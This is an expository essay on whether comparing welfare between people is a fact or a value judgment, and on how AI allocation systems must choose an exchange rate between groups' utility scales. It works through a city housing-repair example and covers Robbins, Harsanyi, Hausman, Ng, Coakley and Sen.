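# Comparing welfare between people as a value judgment in AI systems that weigh groups against each other

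## What an AI system has to compare when it weighs two groups

An interpersonal comparison of welfare is a claim that one person's welfare, or a change in it, is greater than, less than or equal to another person's. In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, the philosopher Christian List (2002) describes a cook who replaces Marmite paté with chocolate crêpes because the guest who finds Marmite revolting will gain far more from the switch than the Marmite connoisseur will lose. People make such judgments every day. An AI system that trades one group's interests against another's must also make them, and must express them as numbers.

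Some of these systems allocate a scarce resource, such as housing. Others need a measure of how bad each kind of error is. A lending model, for example, can refuse a borrower who would have repaid or approve one who then defaults. Chen and Hooker (2022) note in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* that a default is costly for the bank and devastating for the home buyer. Systems that learn from the choices of people who disagree have to merge those people's preferences, but Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?* that no general method turns many individuals' preferences into a complete and rational ordering for society.

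### One group's utility function

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes according to how good they are for one person or group. The numbers may measure preference, happiness, health or something else, and it matters which. In the next example they measure preference, so the outcome the person would choose gets the higher number.

A city has money for one housing repair programme, and an AI system ranks the options for two equally sized groups of tenants, A and B. Programme X mostly repairs buildings where group A lives. Programme Y favours group B. Option Z is to have no programme. For now, suppose that tenants within each group have the same preferences, so that one utility function can represent the group. Group A's utilities for X, Y and Z are 10, 4 and 0; group B's are 2, 6 and 0.

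On the weakest interpretation, these numbers are ordinal, so 10, 4 and 0 give only the order in which A's tenants rank the options. Any numbers in the same order, such as 100, 99 and 0, would do equally well. The order is enough for choosing between certain outcomes, but not when there is risk. Suppose the contractor for X is unreliable, and the choice is between Y for certain and an even chance of X or Z. The gamble averages 5 on the first set of numbers, which is better than Y's 4, but 50 on the second, which is much worse than Y's 99.

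A cardinal utility function also shows relative distances, such as how far Y is above Z compared with how far X is. The usual way to obtain one uses lotteries, which are options that give each outcome a stated probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces this method to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. An interviewer asks a tenant in group A what chance of X, with Z otherwise, she would find exactly as good as Y for certain. If she answers 40 per cent, Y is two-fifths of the way from Z to X, or 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. If a tenant in group B finds X for certain exactly as good as a one-third chance of Y, with Z otherwise, X is a third of the way from Z to Y, or 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

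The method assumes that people value a lottery at its expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet a few conditions behaves as if they valued lotteries this way. The preferences must cover every pair of lotteries and contain no cycles. They must also be continuous, which means that for any lottery ranked between a better and a worse one, some mixture of those two is equally good. Finally, mixing the same third lottery into two others must not reverse the preference between them.

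The interviewer chose two of A's three numbers freely, the 0 for Z and the 10 for X. Another interviewer could have chosen different numbers, and her function would then be a positive affine rescaling of the first, with u becoming a·u + b for some a above 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, where multiplying Celsius by 9/5 and adding 32 gives Fahrenheit.

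Such a rescaling changes none of a person's choices. Between certain outcomes this is plain, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant keeps the order. For a lottery with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ over outcomes with utilities u₁, …, uₙ, the new expected utility is

Σ pᵢ(a·uᵢ + b) = a·Σ pᵢuᵢ + b,

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every lottery's expected utility therefore undergoes the same rescaling as the outcomes, and the better of two lotteries stays the better one. It follows that a and b leave no trace in behaviour. An observer who watched group B choose among every conceivable gamble on repairs could not tell whether its utilities for X, Y and Z were "really" 2, 6 and 0 or 6, 18 and 0.

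### What the sum depends on

To rank the programmes for the whole city, the system needs an aggregation rule, which turns many people's utilities or preferences into one ranking or choice. The simplest is the utilitarian sum, which adds up everyone's utilities with equal weight. Korinek and Balwit describe it as a widely used example. Here is the result with B's original numbers and with B's numbers tripled.

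| Option | A | B | Sum | B, tripled | Sum with B tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 16 |
| Y | 4 | 6 | 10 | 18 | 22 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The city repairs group A's buildings in one case and group B's in the other. The tenants have the same preferences in both cases, so no experiment with lotteries could tell the cases apart.

Let k be the exchange rate, so that one unit on B's scale counts for k units on A's. In a move from X to Y, A loses 6 units and B gains 4 of its own, which are worth 4k on A's scale. Y therefore has the highest total exactly when 4k is greater than 6, or k is greater than 1.5. At k = 1.5, X and Y both total 13. Z never has the highest total at any positive k. The first sum in the table uses k = 1 and the other uses k = 3.

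Adding 100 to all of B's utilities raises every option's total by 100, so the ranking doesn't change. Tripling both groups' utilities doesn't change it either. Only the size of one group's unit relative to the other's, k, matters, and a designer doesn't need to know it exactly. A designer with good grounds to believe that k is somewhere between 2 and 5 can conclude that Y ranks first.

Treating all tenants equally does not determine k. A moral weight is how much a unit of someone's welfare counts in the decision once the size of that unit is known, so a city can believe that all tenants have the same moral weight without knowing whether k is 1 or 3. Adding the raw numbers for the sake of equality amounts to choosing k = 1, and the tenants' behaviour supports that choice no more than it supports k = 3.

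### Levels and units

The exchange rate k is for comparing the sizes of people's gains and losses, which is separate from comparing how well off they are. List defines both kinds of comparison formally. A level comparison is a claim that one person's utility in some state is at least as high as another person's utility in the same or a different state. A unit comparison gives the ratio, λ, of one person's gain or loss to another's when the state changes. In the city's case, the ratio of B's gain to A's loss from the move to Y is 4k/6, and the sum is higher in Y when that ratio is above 1.

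A's utility under X is 10, and B's under Y is 6. Adding 5 to all of B's utilities raises that 6 to 11, above A's 10, without changing anyone's gains or losses. This doesn't affect how a rule that adds utilities ranks the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that such a rule requires everyone's scale to share the same multiplier a, while the constant b may differ from person to person. The change can affect the ranking under a rule that gives priority to whoever is worst off, because changing one group's constant may change which group that is.

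People's choices between lotteries don't determine either kind of comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who rank the same three holidays in the same order and are indifferent to the same gambles between them. The holidays range from living hell to a dream come true for one person, but only from bad to quite bad for the other. Their utility functions can be identical, yet moving each person from the worst holiday to the best would not necessarily do them equal good.

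Housing policy in Los Angeles has used comparisons of both levels and gains, though only with rough stand-ins for welfare. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 75,000 people were without shelter as of January 2024, and that there were 22,266 permanent housing units, most of them already occupied. Local officials used to order the queue by a questionnaire that scores each person's vulnerability from 0 to 17. This is a level comparison, since priority goes to whoever is in the worst position. The AI policies that the researchers showed to 13 policymakers instead assign people to types of help to maximise the expected number who leave homelessness for good, subject to fairness constraints where the city wants them. This objective compares gains and counts everyone's exit equally, which sets the exchange rate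 for a successful exit between any two people at 1.

*A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) notes that prioritizing the most vulnerable people can lead to different outcomes than prioritizing those most likely to make use of a service. Scoring everyone on a common scale doesn't guarantee a sound comparison either. White clients in Los Angeles tended to score higher than others on the vulnerability questionnaire, and Johnston and colleagues report that it did not accurately capture people's true vulnerability. The city's homeless services authority now uses the score to determine eligibility rather than to rank people. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) reports that racial groups received housing at equal rates, but Black residents of permanent supportive housing returned to homelessness more often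 than others. The benefits will therefore look equal if a designer counts homes allocated, but not if the designer counts lasting exits from homelessness.

### Comparisons inside a group

So far each group has had a single set of preferences. Real groups rarely do, so a number such as "group A's utility for X" already depends on comparisons between the group's members. Chen and Hooker propose that AI systems maximise an explicit function of the utilities of everyone affected, and they allow the "stakeholders" in that function to be individuals or whole groups. When a stakeholder is a group, someone has merged its members' utilities before the system weighs that group against another.

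Suppose that half of group A lives on top floors, under leaking roofs, and half on ground floors with damp walls. Top-floor tenants have utilities of 18 for X and 2 for Y, ground-floor tenants have 2 for X and 6 for Y, and everyone has 0 for Z. The averages are 10 for X and 4 for Y, the city's original figures. But those averages treat a unit on a ground-floor tenant's scale as equal to a unit on a top-floor tenant's. Doubling the ground-floor numbers, which again changes nobody's choices, raises the averages to 11 and 7. Group A then loses 4 units instead of 6 in the move from X to Y, and the threshold for k drops from 1.5 to 1. Tripling the original ground-floor numbers raises the averages to 12 and 10 and lowers the threshold to 0.5. The plain sum with k = 1 then picks Y, by 16 to 14, although group B's numbers have not changed.

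If all members of a group had the same preferences, their average would be a rescaled version of any one member's function, and comparisons between members would affect only the group's unit, k. When members disagree, those comparisons also determine whether the group favours one programme over another, and how strongly. Reporting results by group therefore still involves comparing people, but part of that comparison happens at an earlier step, where a reader of the final ranking is unlikely to look.

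### A measurement or an assumption

The result in the example depends on whether k exceeds 1.5, and the tenants' choices don't show whether it does. Should the designer look k up as a measurement or take responsibility for it as an assumption?

Anyone can convert between two thermometers marked in different degrees by putting both into melting ice and then into boiling water. For utility, the difficulty is finding a shared reference point like these. Luce and Raiffa wrote in 1957 that there seems to be no "outside thing" which both persons can measure to relate their units, and Caradonna and Raines (2026) quote the passage at the head of *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. Caradonna and Raines try to supply one. They call utilities comparable when some common transfer, such as an extra unit of a particular good, raises everyone's utility by the same amount. However, more than one such unit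 is often available, and the resulting sums generally rank society's options differently, so choosing the unit takes further economic or normative considerations. They also don't claim that utilities in a common unit reflect what each person actually feels.

The same paper reports a broad consensus among economists that any systematic way of making these comparisons must draw on normative judgments from outside. List agrees that evidence alone does not determine the comparisons, but he denies that this makes them impossible or arbitrary. He argues that people can settle them by giving certain states of affairs a normative significance, or by assuming a fixed link between utility and something observable. Engineers who design controllers for many agents also depend on such judgments. In *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), the form of the social ordering depends on both the axioms and which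 comparisons of welfare across agents the designer admits.

Whether a comparison of two people's welfare is a factual claim or a value judgment has been disputed since the 1930s, and the answer changes what the city should ask of its designer. If k is a measurement, the designer owes the city the best available estimate and an honest margin of error. Someone has to choose k if it is an assumption, and that person must be accountable to the tenants who lose by the choice.

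## Whether a comparison of two people's welfare states a fact

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the economist Lionel Robbins made the best-known case against treating comparisons of people's welfare as measurements. He was responding to a popular argument for redistribution, which held that an extra pound gives less satisfaction to a rich man than to a poor one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction, provided that production doesn't suffer much. Robbins objected that a rich man might in principle get far more satisfaction from money than a poor man does, and that no scientific method could show whether he did.

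### Robbins and the missing test

Robbins held that a scientific claim must be testable by observation or introspection. Observation shows what people do and say, and introspection shows a person only her own satisfactions, so neither lets anyone measure A's satisfaction against B's. He concluded that the comparison has to come from outside science. Robbins admitted that people make such comparisons every day, but he took the variety of the assumptions behind them as evidence that these are conventions, as Scarantino recounts in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*.

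The economist Stanley Jevons raised this worry before Robbins did. He wrote in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that nobody could discover this if the ratio were the same in all directions. *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good* (Coakley 2015) quotes the passage. Tripling group B's utilities in the city's example is a difference of this kind.

Several of Robbins's colleagues thought he had set the standard too high. Fraser replied in 1932 that all social relations involve ultimate uncertainties like this one, and Souter added a year later that every science, including pure mathematics, rests on conventions somewhere. In 1938 Hutchison suggested that economists could define a comparison of utilities by people's observable reactions to stimuli. That would make comparisons testable, but only because the definition equates similar reactions with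 similar utilities, an equation Robbins doubted.

Robbins kept his position, though his wording changed. Scarantino points out that Robbins called comparisons conventional in the *Essay* but judgments of value in the preface to the second edition. These are different claims, because a person can follow a convention, such as that water freezes at 0 on the Celsius scale, without taking a view about what is good. A claim also doesn't become a value judgment because nobody can verify it. No one will ever find out how many people crossed London Bridge on a particular day in 1400, but the number is still a matter of fact.

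The values that enter a claim need not be ethical. Davis (1992), in *Interpretation of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the examples of judging an inference valid and preferring a concise proof to a long one. He concludes that Robbins never showed comparisons to be normative, in the sense of evaluating social arrangements as just, fair or good for welfare.

Getting from "unverifiable" to "value judgment" therefore requires another premise, that a claim no one can test must express a valuation. Economists of the time had reasons to find this premise natural. *Value Judgements, Positivism and Utility Comparisons in Economics* (Drakopoulos 2022) traces Robbins's position to positivism, which took physics as the model for every science and excluded ethical and metaphysical elements. According to Drakopoulos, most economists still reject comparisons of welfare between people as value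 judgments, even though the usual justifications of progressive taxation and social insurance depend on such comparisons.

Some of Robbins's younger associates tried to give policy advice without comparing people's welfare. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed recommending a policy whenever its winners could fully compensate its losers and still come out ahead. They left it to politicians to decide whether the winners should pay. Scitovsky showed two years later that a policy and its reversal can both pass this test. Little then objected that anyone who recommends a policy because it passes is making a value judgment, even without interpersonal comparisons, because they assume that possible compensation makes a policy desirable.

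*Interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Hammond, 1991) opens with a passage from 1938 in which Robbins describes his own comparisons between people as more like judgments of value than judgments of verifiable fact. Some of his friends regarded the assumption that people are equally capable of satisfaction as part of economic science. Robbins thought that it came from outside and that "its justification is more ethical than scientific", but he considered the disagreement unimportant in practice, because both sides wanted economists to make such assumptions and explore their implications. By Robbins's standard, the city's designer may make this assumption about the two groups of tenants and work out which programme follows, but should not present it as a finding.

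### Harsanyi's inference from likeness

In 1955 John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, argued that comparisons of welfare between people are factual propositions, not value judgments. He based them on principles of inductive logic, or reasoning from evidence to what is probably true. According to one of these principles, if two people behave similarly in every relevant way that anyone can observe, there is no good reason to assume that they differ in some way that nobody can. The thousandfold difference in susceptibility that Jevons imagined between two minds would be a hidden difference of this kind.

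Two tenants, one from each group, might have similar health, upbringing and income, and both might lie awake when rain comes through the ceiling and miss work afterwards. Harsanyi's principle would then support the conclusion that the leak harms them about equally. If only one of them has asthma, that observable difference is a reason to think that damp harms her more.

The inference also requires taking another person's point of view, which in Harsanyi's account is done through empathy. The person making the comparison imagines living the other's life so completely that she adopts the other's preferences, a condition he called the similarity postulate. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, reports that Harsanyi defended the postulate pragmatically, as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis available.

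Robbins could not dismiss this argument merely because it relies on a preference for simple hypotheses. Scarantino argues that Robbins would have accepted simplicity and accuracy as proper standards for choosing between economic theories. But the assumption that two tenants have equally sensitive minds depends more on simplicity than most hypotheses do, because no purchase or gamble could refute it, for the reason Jevons gave. By comparison, an astronomer who assumes that there is no further planet can be proved wrong with a telescope. Unless other evidence bears on the question, such as evidence about nervous systems, simplicity is the only reason to accept the assumption about the tenants.

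### The observer who might be anyone

To rank whole societies, Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being each of the n people in them. If she turns out to be a certain tenant, she gets that tenant's circumstances and also that tenant's preferences. She is rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, so she ranks each option x by its expected utility,

V(x) = (1/n) Σ uᵢ(x),

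which is the average of everyone's utilities.

In the city, the observer has an even chance of belonging to group A or group B. With k as the exchange rate, programme X is worth ½·10 + ½·2k = 5 + k to her, and programme Y is worth ½·4 + ½·6k = 2 + 3k. She prefers Y when k is above 1.5, the same threshold as before. The thought experiment therefore can't be used to find k, because its result depends on k. Harsanyi addressed this with conversion ratios, which put everybody's utility function into a common unit. Gandjour repeats the criticism that such ratios give everyone a uniform scale without showing how intense anyone's preferences are.

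A further objection is that the choice depends on the observer's attitude to risk. If k is 1, programme X offers her an even chance of 10 or 2, and Y an even chance of 4 or 6. The averages are 6 and 5, so Harsanyi's observer chooses X. A more cautious observer might rank the programmes by multiplying the two figures, which penalises a very low one. She gets 20 for X and 24 for Y, so she chooses Y. Both observers are impartial between the groups and agree about every tenant's utility.

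Harsanyi could answer that the utilities already reflect attitudes to risk, because the interviewer obtained them from the tenants' choices between lotteries. But those lotteries were about which repairs a tenant would get. No tenant faces the risk of being one tenant or another, and the tenants' choices don't show how cautious the observer should be about that risk.

Davis raises this objection and adds that Harsanyi has to defend the observer by appealing to the impartiality she ought to have. Davis thinks this undermines the claim that comparisons are purely factual, but it undermines the ranking of societies more than the comparison itself. Giving the observer an equal chance of being each tenant assumes that every tenant has the same moral weight, whereas the inference from likeness was about how much a leaking roof harms each of them. A person could accept that inference and still refuse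 to rank housing programmes as if they were gambles over whom to be.

An observer's imagination also has limits. Gandjour describes an example from the legal scholar Matthew Adler, in which an observer born in 1980 must compare a life in the first century BC with one in the sixteenth century AD. Adler argues that the observer could not have been born at either time without being someone else. He replaces empathy with sympathy, so the observer asks which outcome she would want for a person's sake instead of imagining being that person. This avoids the identity puzzle, but the observer then relies on her own view of what is good for people and may overrule their preferences.

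### When welfare is nothing but preference satisfaction

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the difficulty of comparing people's welfare comes from a theory many economists hold, that a person is well off to the extent that her preferences are satisfied. A preference is satisfied when the world is as she prefers it to be, whether or not she feels any satisfaction. Hausman took this theory literally and asked what could make it true that one person's preferences are better satisfied than another's.

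If preferences are ordinal, comparing a tenant in group A with a tenant in group B means saying whose situation is higher up in her own ranking. This is possible at the extremes, when one tenant has her most preferred option, and so everything she wants, while the other has her least preferred, and so nothing she wants. Between the extremes, the rankings give only an order, with no distances to measure. Counting the options above and below a tenant's position doesn't help, since "repair the roof" could be one option or twenty, one for each kind of tile. Once lotteries count as options, there are infinitely many on both sides. Even if someone found a way to count, the result would depend on how many possibilities each tenant happened to have imagined, which has no moral importance.

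Hausman also considered the economist Kenneth Arrow's proposal to rank combinations of a person and a situation, such as "being this tenant under programme X" and "being that tenant under programme Y". Hausman asked whose preferences such a ranking would represent. A bystander might prefer to be the first tenant out of admiration, which has no bearing on who is better off. If the bystander prefers it because she believes the first tenant is better off, her preference depends on the comparison, so it can't be what makes the comparison true.

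Whether cardinal preferences can be compared between people depends on whether each person's scale has a top and a bottom. If it has neither, every position has infinite distance above and below it. If it has both, Hausman argued that the only correct method is to set everyone's worst conceivable outcome at 0 and best at 1. Two people at the bottom have no preferences satisfied, so on this theory neither can be worse off than the other. His argument uses no premise about fairness. But the method also implies that someone who can imagine greater bliss than her neighbour is worse off in the same circumstances, because her life falls further short of the best she can conceive.

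Hausman took this as a reason to reject the preference theory of welfare, because moral life requires comparisons and the theory either rules them out or gives implausible ones. He agreed with Robbins that nobody can compare levels of ordinal utility, but not with Robbins's reason, that people cannot introspect on other minds. Calling the comparisons value judgments does not solve the problem either, because an ordinal ranking contains no distances and a commitment to equality cannot add them.

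All of this assumes that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. If welfare is felt experience, then two tenants who spend the night under a leaking roof each feel some amount of misery, and it makes sense to ask who feels more. The economist Ng takes this view in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. He points out that one person's preference for an ant bite over being thrown into boiling water is much stronger than another person's preference for no ant bite over an ant bite. Precise comparisons may be hard when the difference is smaller, but Ng insists that they are still possible in principle.

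A comparison of welfare can be about felt experience, but it still needs a unit. Ng takes his from Francis Edgeworth, who assumed in 1881 that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice is equal for everyone. Edgeworth called this a first principle incapable of proof. Ng derives it from another principle, in essence that society is better off when half its members are noticeably better off and the other half are not noticeably worse off. The tenants' misery may be a fact, but Ng's argument for counting their smallest noticeable improvements the same as other people's depends on this ethical claim about what makes a society better.

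### Justified belief without certainty

Coakley thinks that sceptics ask for too much. To decide on a policy, people need only justified beliefs about welfare, and a justified belief can turn out false. He imagines ten students who each cut one piece of red string and one piece of blue. Seven report that their red piece is longer, and three that their blue piece is. Nobody knows the actual lengths. Coakley argues that one should believe the red pieces are longer in total, because there is no evidence that any particular student's string is unusually long. The mere possibility that one student cut more blue string than everyone else put together doesn't justify giving that student's report extra weight.

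He applies the same reasoning to welfare with two requirements: beliefs must not favour anyone's information without a reason, and beliefs about the total must fit beliefs about the individuals. From these he derives a rule for cases where only rankings are available. The rule scores each option by taking the number of other options each person ranks below it, subtracting the number she ranks above it, and adding up the results for everyone. The option with the highest score is most likely to contain the most welfare.

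One tenant from each group in the city ranks programmes X, Y and Z. A programme's score from each tenant is the number of programmes she ranks below it minus the number she ranks above it. Group A's tenant ranks X first, Y second and Z last, which gives X 2 and Y 0. Group B's tenant ranks Y first, X second and Z last, which gives Y 2 and X 0, so X and Y tie. Suppose a cheaper version of X is added to the list. Group A's tenant ranks it just below X and above Y, and group B's tenant ranks it just below X and above Z. X now scores 4 in total and Y scores 2, although neither tenant has changed her mind about X or Y.

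Coakley anticipates this sort of problem with the example of a king who can take all of a peasant's property, take three-quarters of it and dig turnips for a week, or take half. Counting only these three options ranks taking everything above taking three-quarters, which Coakley calls absurd. He answers that the list of options must come from a theory of what is good for people and all the available evidence, not just the options on offer. This is sensible, but it requires a non-arbitrary way of listing options, which Hausman argued does not exist. Coakley can reply that he uses positions in a ranking only as evidence of welfare, whereas on the theory Hausman targets, welfare consists only of those positions. This reply works if there are amounts of welfare for the rankings to be evidence of.

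He also considers the possibility that there are no such amounts. The overall good might then be whatever a justified combination of all the evidence about individuals would yield, so the standards for combining evidence would help determine the answer. Coakley gives two separate reasons for the requirement not to favour anyone's information. The first is methodological and resembles Harsanyi's principle about hidden differences. The second is that everyone deserves equal moral concern. A comparison that relies on the second reason has an ethical premise and also risks confusing the size of a tenant's gain with the moral weight that gain should have.

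Treating k as uncertain raises a further difficulty. Suppose the city's designer thinks k is equally likely to be 1 or 3. In the move from X to Y, group B gains 4 of its own units, worth either 4 or 12 of A's. The average is 8, which is more than the 6 that A loses, so Y is better. But the designer could just as well calculate in B's units, where A's loss of 6 is worth either 6 or 2. That averages 4, the same as B's gain, so X and Y tie. The designer must therefore decide which group's unit to hold fixed before averaging, and the probabilities for k don't settle that.

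### Descriptions with values in them

Davis holds that interpersonal comparisons both describe something and contain values, as do many claims in the science of well-being. He compares them to the statement that Smith is an airline pilot. That statement is factual, but it implies that Smith ought not to crash the plane, because "airline pilot" partly means someone who is supposed to keep the plane in the air. Davis calls such concepts functional.

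He thinks an interpersonal comparison works the same way. From "moving this good from Smith to Jones adds more to Jones's utility than it takes from Smith's" he infers that someone ought to move it. The inference needs the further premise that transfers which raise total utility ought to happen. He thinks this premise is part of the concept of an interpersonal comparison, because people make such comparisons only to find those transfers.

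This is hard to accept, because people compare welfare for many other purposes. Los Angeles officials scored homeless people's vulnerability to help the worst off first, which can lower the total gain. A judge might agree that a stolen bicycle does the thief more good than it did the owner and still order its return. Someone who thinks that pilots may crash planes at will has misunderstood what a pilot is, but the judge has not misunderstood the word "more".

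Davis has a better argument about the values we need in order to understand other people. He draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we must use our own standards of consistency and of what is worth wanting when we attribute beliefs and desires to others. Davis argues that because interpretation is impossible without such standards, nobody chooses them with a policy in mind, and they do not make the comparison subjective. His test for subjectivity is whether the person making the comparison could choose the values in it.

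The test is useful, but it doesn't clearly favour Davis's conclusion. A housing officer who reads the tenants' complaints must assume that they mostly mean what they say and want what they ask for. That assumption doesn't settle how much worse "unbearable" is in one tenant's letter than in another's. Gandjour reports Weintraub's objection that interpreting people's behaviour doesn't enable anyone to compare the strengths of their preferences, and merely forces the interpreter to give everyone the same scale. If Weintraub is right, the values that nobody can avoid are not enough to determine k.

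### Comparisons as ethical choices

Hammond accepts the ethical element that Robbins identified and builds on it. He regards ethics as very close to normative decision theory, the study of how one ought to choose, and favours an idealised utilitarianism with what he calls an ethical concept of utility. On this view, a comparison gets its meaning from the choices it would justify. Saying that k is 3 means that a good decision-maker would give up as many as three units of group A's utility to secure one unit of group B's. Nobody needs to observe the tenants' mental states to make this comparison, because it is not a claim about them.

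This makes comparisons meaningful but limits what they can explain. A decision-maker who gives group B's tenants a moral weight w relative to A's chooses Y whenever w times k is above 1.5. If she picks Y, she may believe that B's gain is larger than A's loss, or she may believe that k is 1 and that B's tenants deserve double weight because the city neglected them for years. Her choices reveal only the product of w and k. A tenant in group A who loses her repairs would want to know which she believed, since the tenant could dispute the first belief with evidence about living conditions and the second with evidence about the city's past conduct.

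The reasoning may also be circular. If "B's gain is larger" means that the city ought to choose Y, it can't be the city's reason for choosing Y.

### Nero and the fire

The economist Amartya Sen asked whether Nero's gain in welfare from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, reports the question as part of Sen's argument that some rough comparisons are so obvious that any reasonable ethical theory should recognise them. Someone who thinks comparisons are always baseless has to say that the question has no answer, or that nobody has reason to prefer one answer to the other.

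Suppose that lightning started the fire and that one innocent spectator on a distant hill enjoyed the glow. It still seems clear that the Romans lost more than the spectator gained, and there is nobody to condemn, so a sceptic can't explain this verdict as condemnation of Nero. The view that everyone counts equally, which the sceptic might offer next, isn't enough to explain it either. A person can hold that view and still ask how much each Roman lost, and if the spectator's pleasure were large enough, counting everyone equally would favour the fire.

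So the example counts against blanket scepticism, but it doesn't show what makes the verdict correct. Ng would say it is the amount of suffering, and Hammond could say it is what a good decision-maker would choose. Hausman can accept the verdict too, because he doubts that everyday comparisons are about preference satisfaction.

A judgment about Rome doesn't settle closer cases. Sen proposed using a range of exchange rates and ranking one option above another only if it comes out ahead at every rate in the range. Pivato makes the same point with two imaginary people, Zara, who is safe and healthy, and Juan, who is in a concentration camp. Zara is better off by any standard, but if they lived in similar conditions, it might be impossible to say who was better off. Pivato argues that such rough comparisons are enough to decide whether to fund disaster relief, or whether to quarantine a few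 people to stop a deadly plague. They may not be enough for the city, whose choice depends on whether k is above or below 1.5.

### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that the city cannot compare group A's loss with group B's gain may mean that there is no fact about whether the loss is larger than the gain, smaller or equal. Hausman's argument supports this claim for the middle positions in ordinal rankings, on the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction. If the claim is true, no survey could improve the designer's estimate of k, because there would be nothing to estimate.

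The claim that nobody can know how two people's welfare compares is different from the claim that there is no fact to know. Robbins's point about introspection supports at most the first claim, which Harsanyi and Coakley both dispute. If they are right, the designer can have better or worse grounds for choosing a value of k.

A comparison can also depend on a convention. Once people accept Hutchison's definition, for instance, anyone can check by observing reactions whether B's gain is larger. Conventions are often harmless, as with temperature scales, but the choice of convention for k can determine whether group A or group B gets the repairs, so the tenants are entitled to ask for the reasons for it.

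Finally, the comparison doesn't recommend a programme by itself, though someone may object that it does. "B gains more than A loses" supports programme Y only if the city also accepts that the larger gain should take priority over the smaller loss. This is true whether k is a fact, a guess or a convention. A tenant in group A could agree that k is 3 and still argue that the city had promised to repair her building first.

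## Telling objective information from judgement-based information

Some disagreements about the housing programmes are about facts and others are about priorities, so the designer needs to know which inputs can be settled with evidence. People can check objective information, such as the age of a roof, without taking a view on what ought to count. Judgement-based information depends on someone's view of what matters or how much it matters, such as a rule that a child's lost night of sleep counts double.

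A designer can test whether an entry is objective or judgement-based by imagining two careful people who have the same evidence but different moral views, and asking whether they would record the same thing. Both would write that the roof is 31 years old. But if the form asks for the "seriousness" of damp from 1 to 5, someone who cares only about health might write 2 for a wall that makes nobody ill, while someone who also cares about the shame of inviting guests into a mouldy room might write 4. The test only works if the two views differ on the point at issue, because two people who both care only about health could agree on every score.

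The two people also need to observe from the same position. Gilardone and Baujard (2013), in *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy*, describe Amartya Sen's idea that what people observe can depend on their position without being a matter of taste. The moon's size relative to the sun may look different from Earth and from space, and a traveller's estimate of it changes on the way. Similarly, a top-floor tenant hears a drip that an inspector on the ground floor misses. Their reports differ even though neither has judged what ought to count.

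People can also disagree because they have little evidence. Two forecasters may disagree about next winter's rainfall, but they will know who was right once the winter is over. The two people scoring the damp could agree on every fact about the wall and still give it scores of 2 and 4.

### Three meanings of "judgment"

A surveyor who judges that a ceiling has a 20 per cent chance of falling this winter is estimating a fact. Another surveyor may say 10 per cent, but neither figure depends on how much a fallen ceiling matters. A tenant who judges that the damp makes her miserable is reporting on her own life by her own standards, and the designer can record her report without sharing those standards. A councillor who judges that families with children should come first is taking a view about what should count, and only this third kind of judgment is normative. A designer who confuses these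 three kinds of judgment may present a priority as expertise, or dismiss a tenant's report as mere opinion.

A designer can also record the councillor's view as a fact about her. Anyone can verify that she puts families first. But a designer who doubles families' utilities because of her view either agrees with her or thinks her opinion should decide the matter.

Dietrich (2006), in *Welfarism, preferencism, judgmentism*, separates three kinds of information that a ranking of social states could use: people's welfare, their preferences and their moral judgments. A tenant in group A might be healthier under programme X, prefer Y because her mother lives in one of group B's buildings, and believe that the city should draw lots. Dietrich discusses objections to using only one kind of information, but also finds that combining several leads to an impossibility result, because amounts of one kind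 can't be compared with amounts of another. The designer would have to decide how much of the tenant's health outweighs her belief about drawing lots, which means weighing different kinds of information about the same person. According to Dietrich, measuring the information on non-cardinal scales could overcome the impossibility.

### Six inputs

Most inputs that a designer might use combine an entry that passes the test with a further step that doesn't.

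| Input | What both people would record | Where they could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Income | The household's pay and benefits last month | How much good an extra pound does |
| Stated choice | The tenant chose X over Y in a survey | Whether X is better for her |
| Time taken to choose | She answered in four seconds | Whether she cares more than a slower tenant |
| Life-satisfaction score | She answered 7 out of 10 | Whether satisfaction is what matters, and whether her 7 equals another person's |
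| Health-state value | How many healthy years she would accept in place of ten with asthma | Whose answers to use, and how to combine them |
| Relative cost of two errors | The price of an inspection and of an emergency repair | How much worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm |

Income comes closest to being objective information, but values can affect even how the data is prepared. A city that divides household income by the number of people in the home treats a baby's needs as equal to an adult's. The same resource can also do people different amounts of good. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loan to someone who can repay it and to someone who can't.

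A stated choice is harder to classify because it can raise both factual questions and questions of judgement. A tenant may choose X because she wrongly believes that it includes new windows, and two careful people who knew this would both correct for it. If she chooses X so that a family she dislikes stays in a damp flat, they may agree about her motive and still disagree about whether her preference should count.

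The time a tenant takes to answer may depend on how strongly she prefers X, but also on how fast she reads. The designer could check how answering time relates to strength of preference for one tenant by comparing her times with her choices between lotteries. But lotteries don't give two tenants a common unit, so they can't show that four seconds means the same strength of preference in both. The designer could assume that the link is the same for every tenant, in the way List allows. This assumption need not be a moral view, but nobody can check it against the tenants' choices, so the designer should record the link as an assumption and only the seconds as data.

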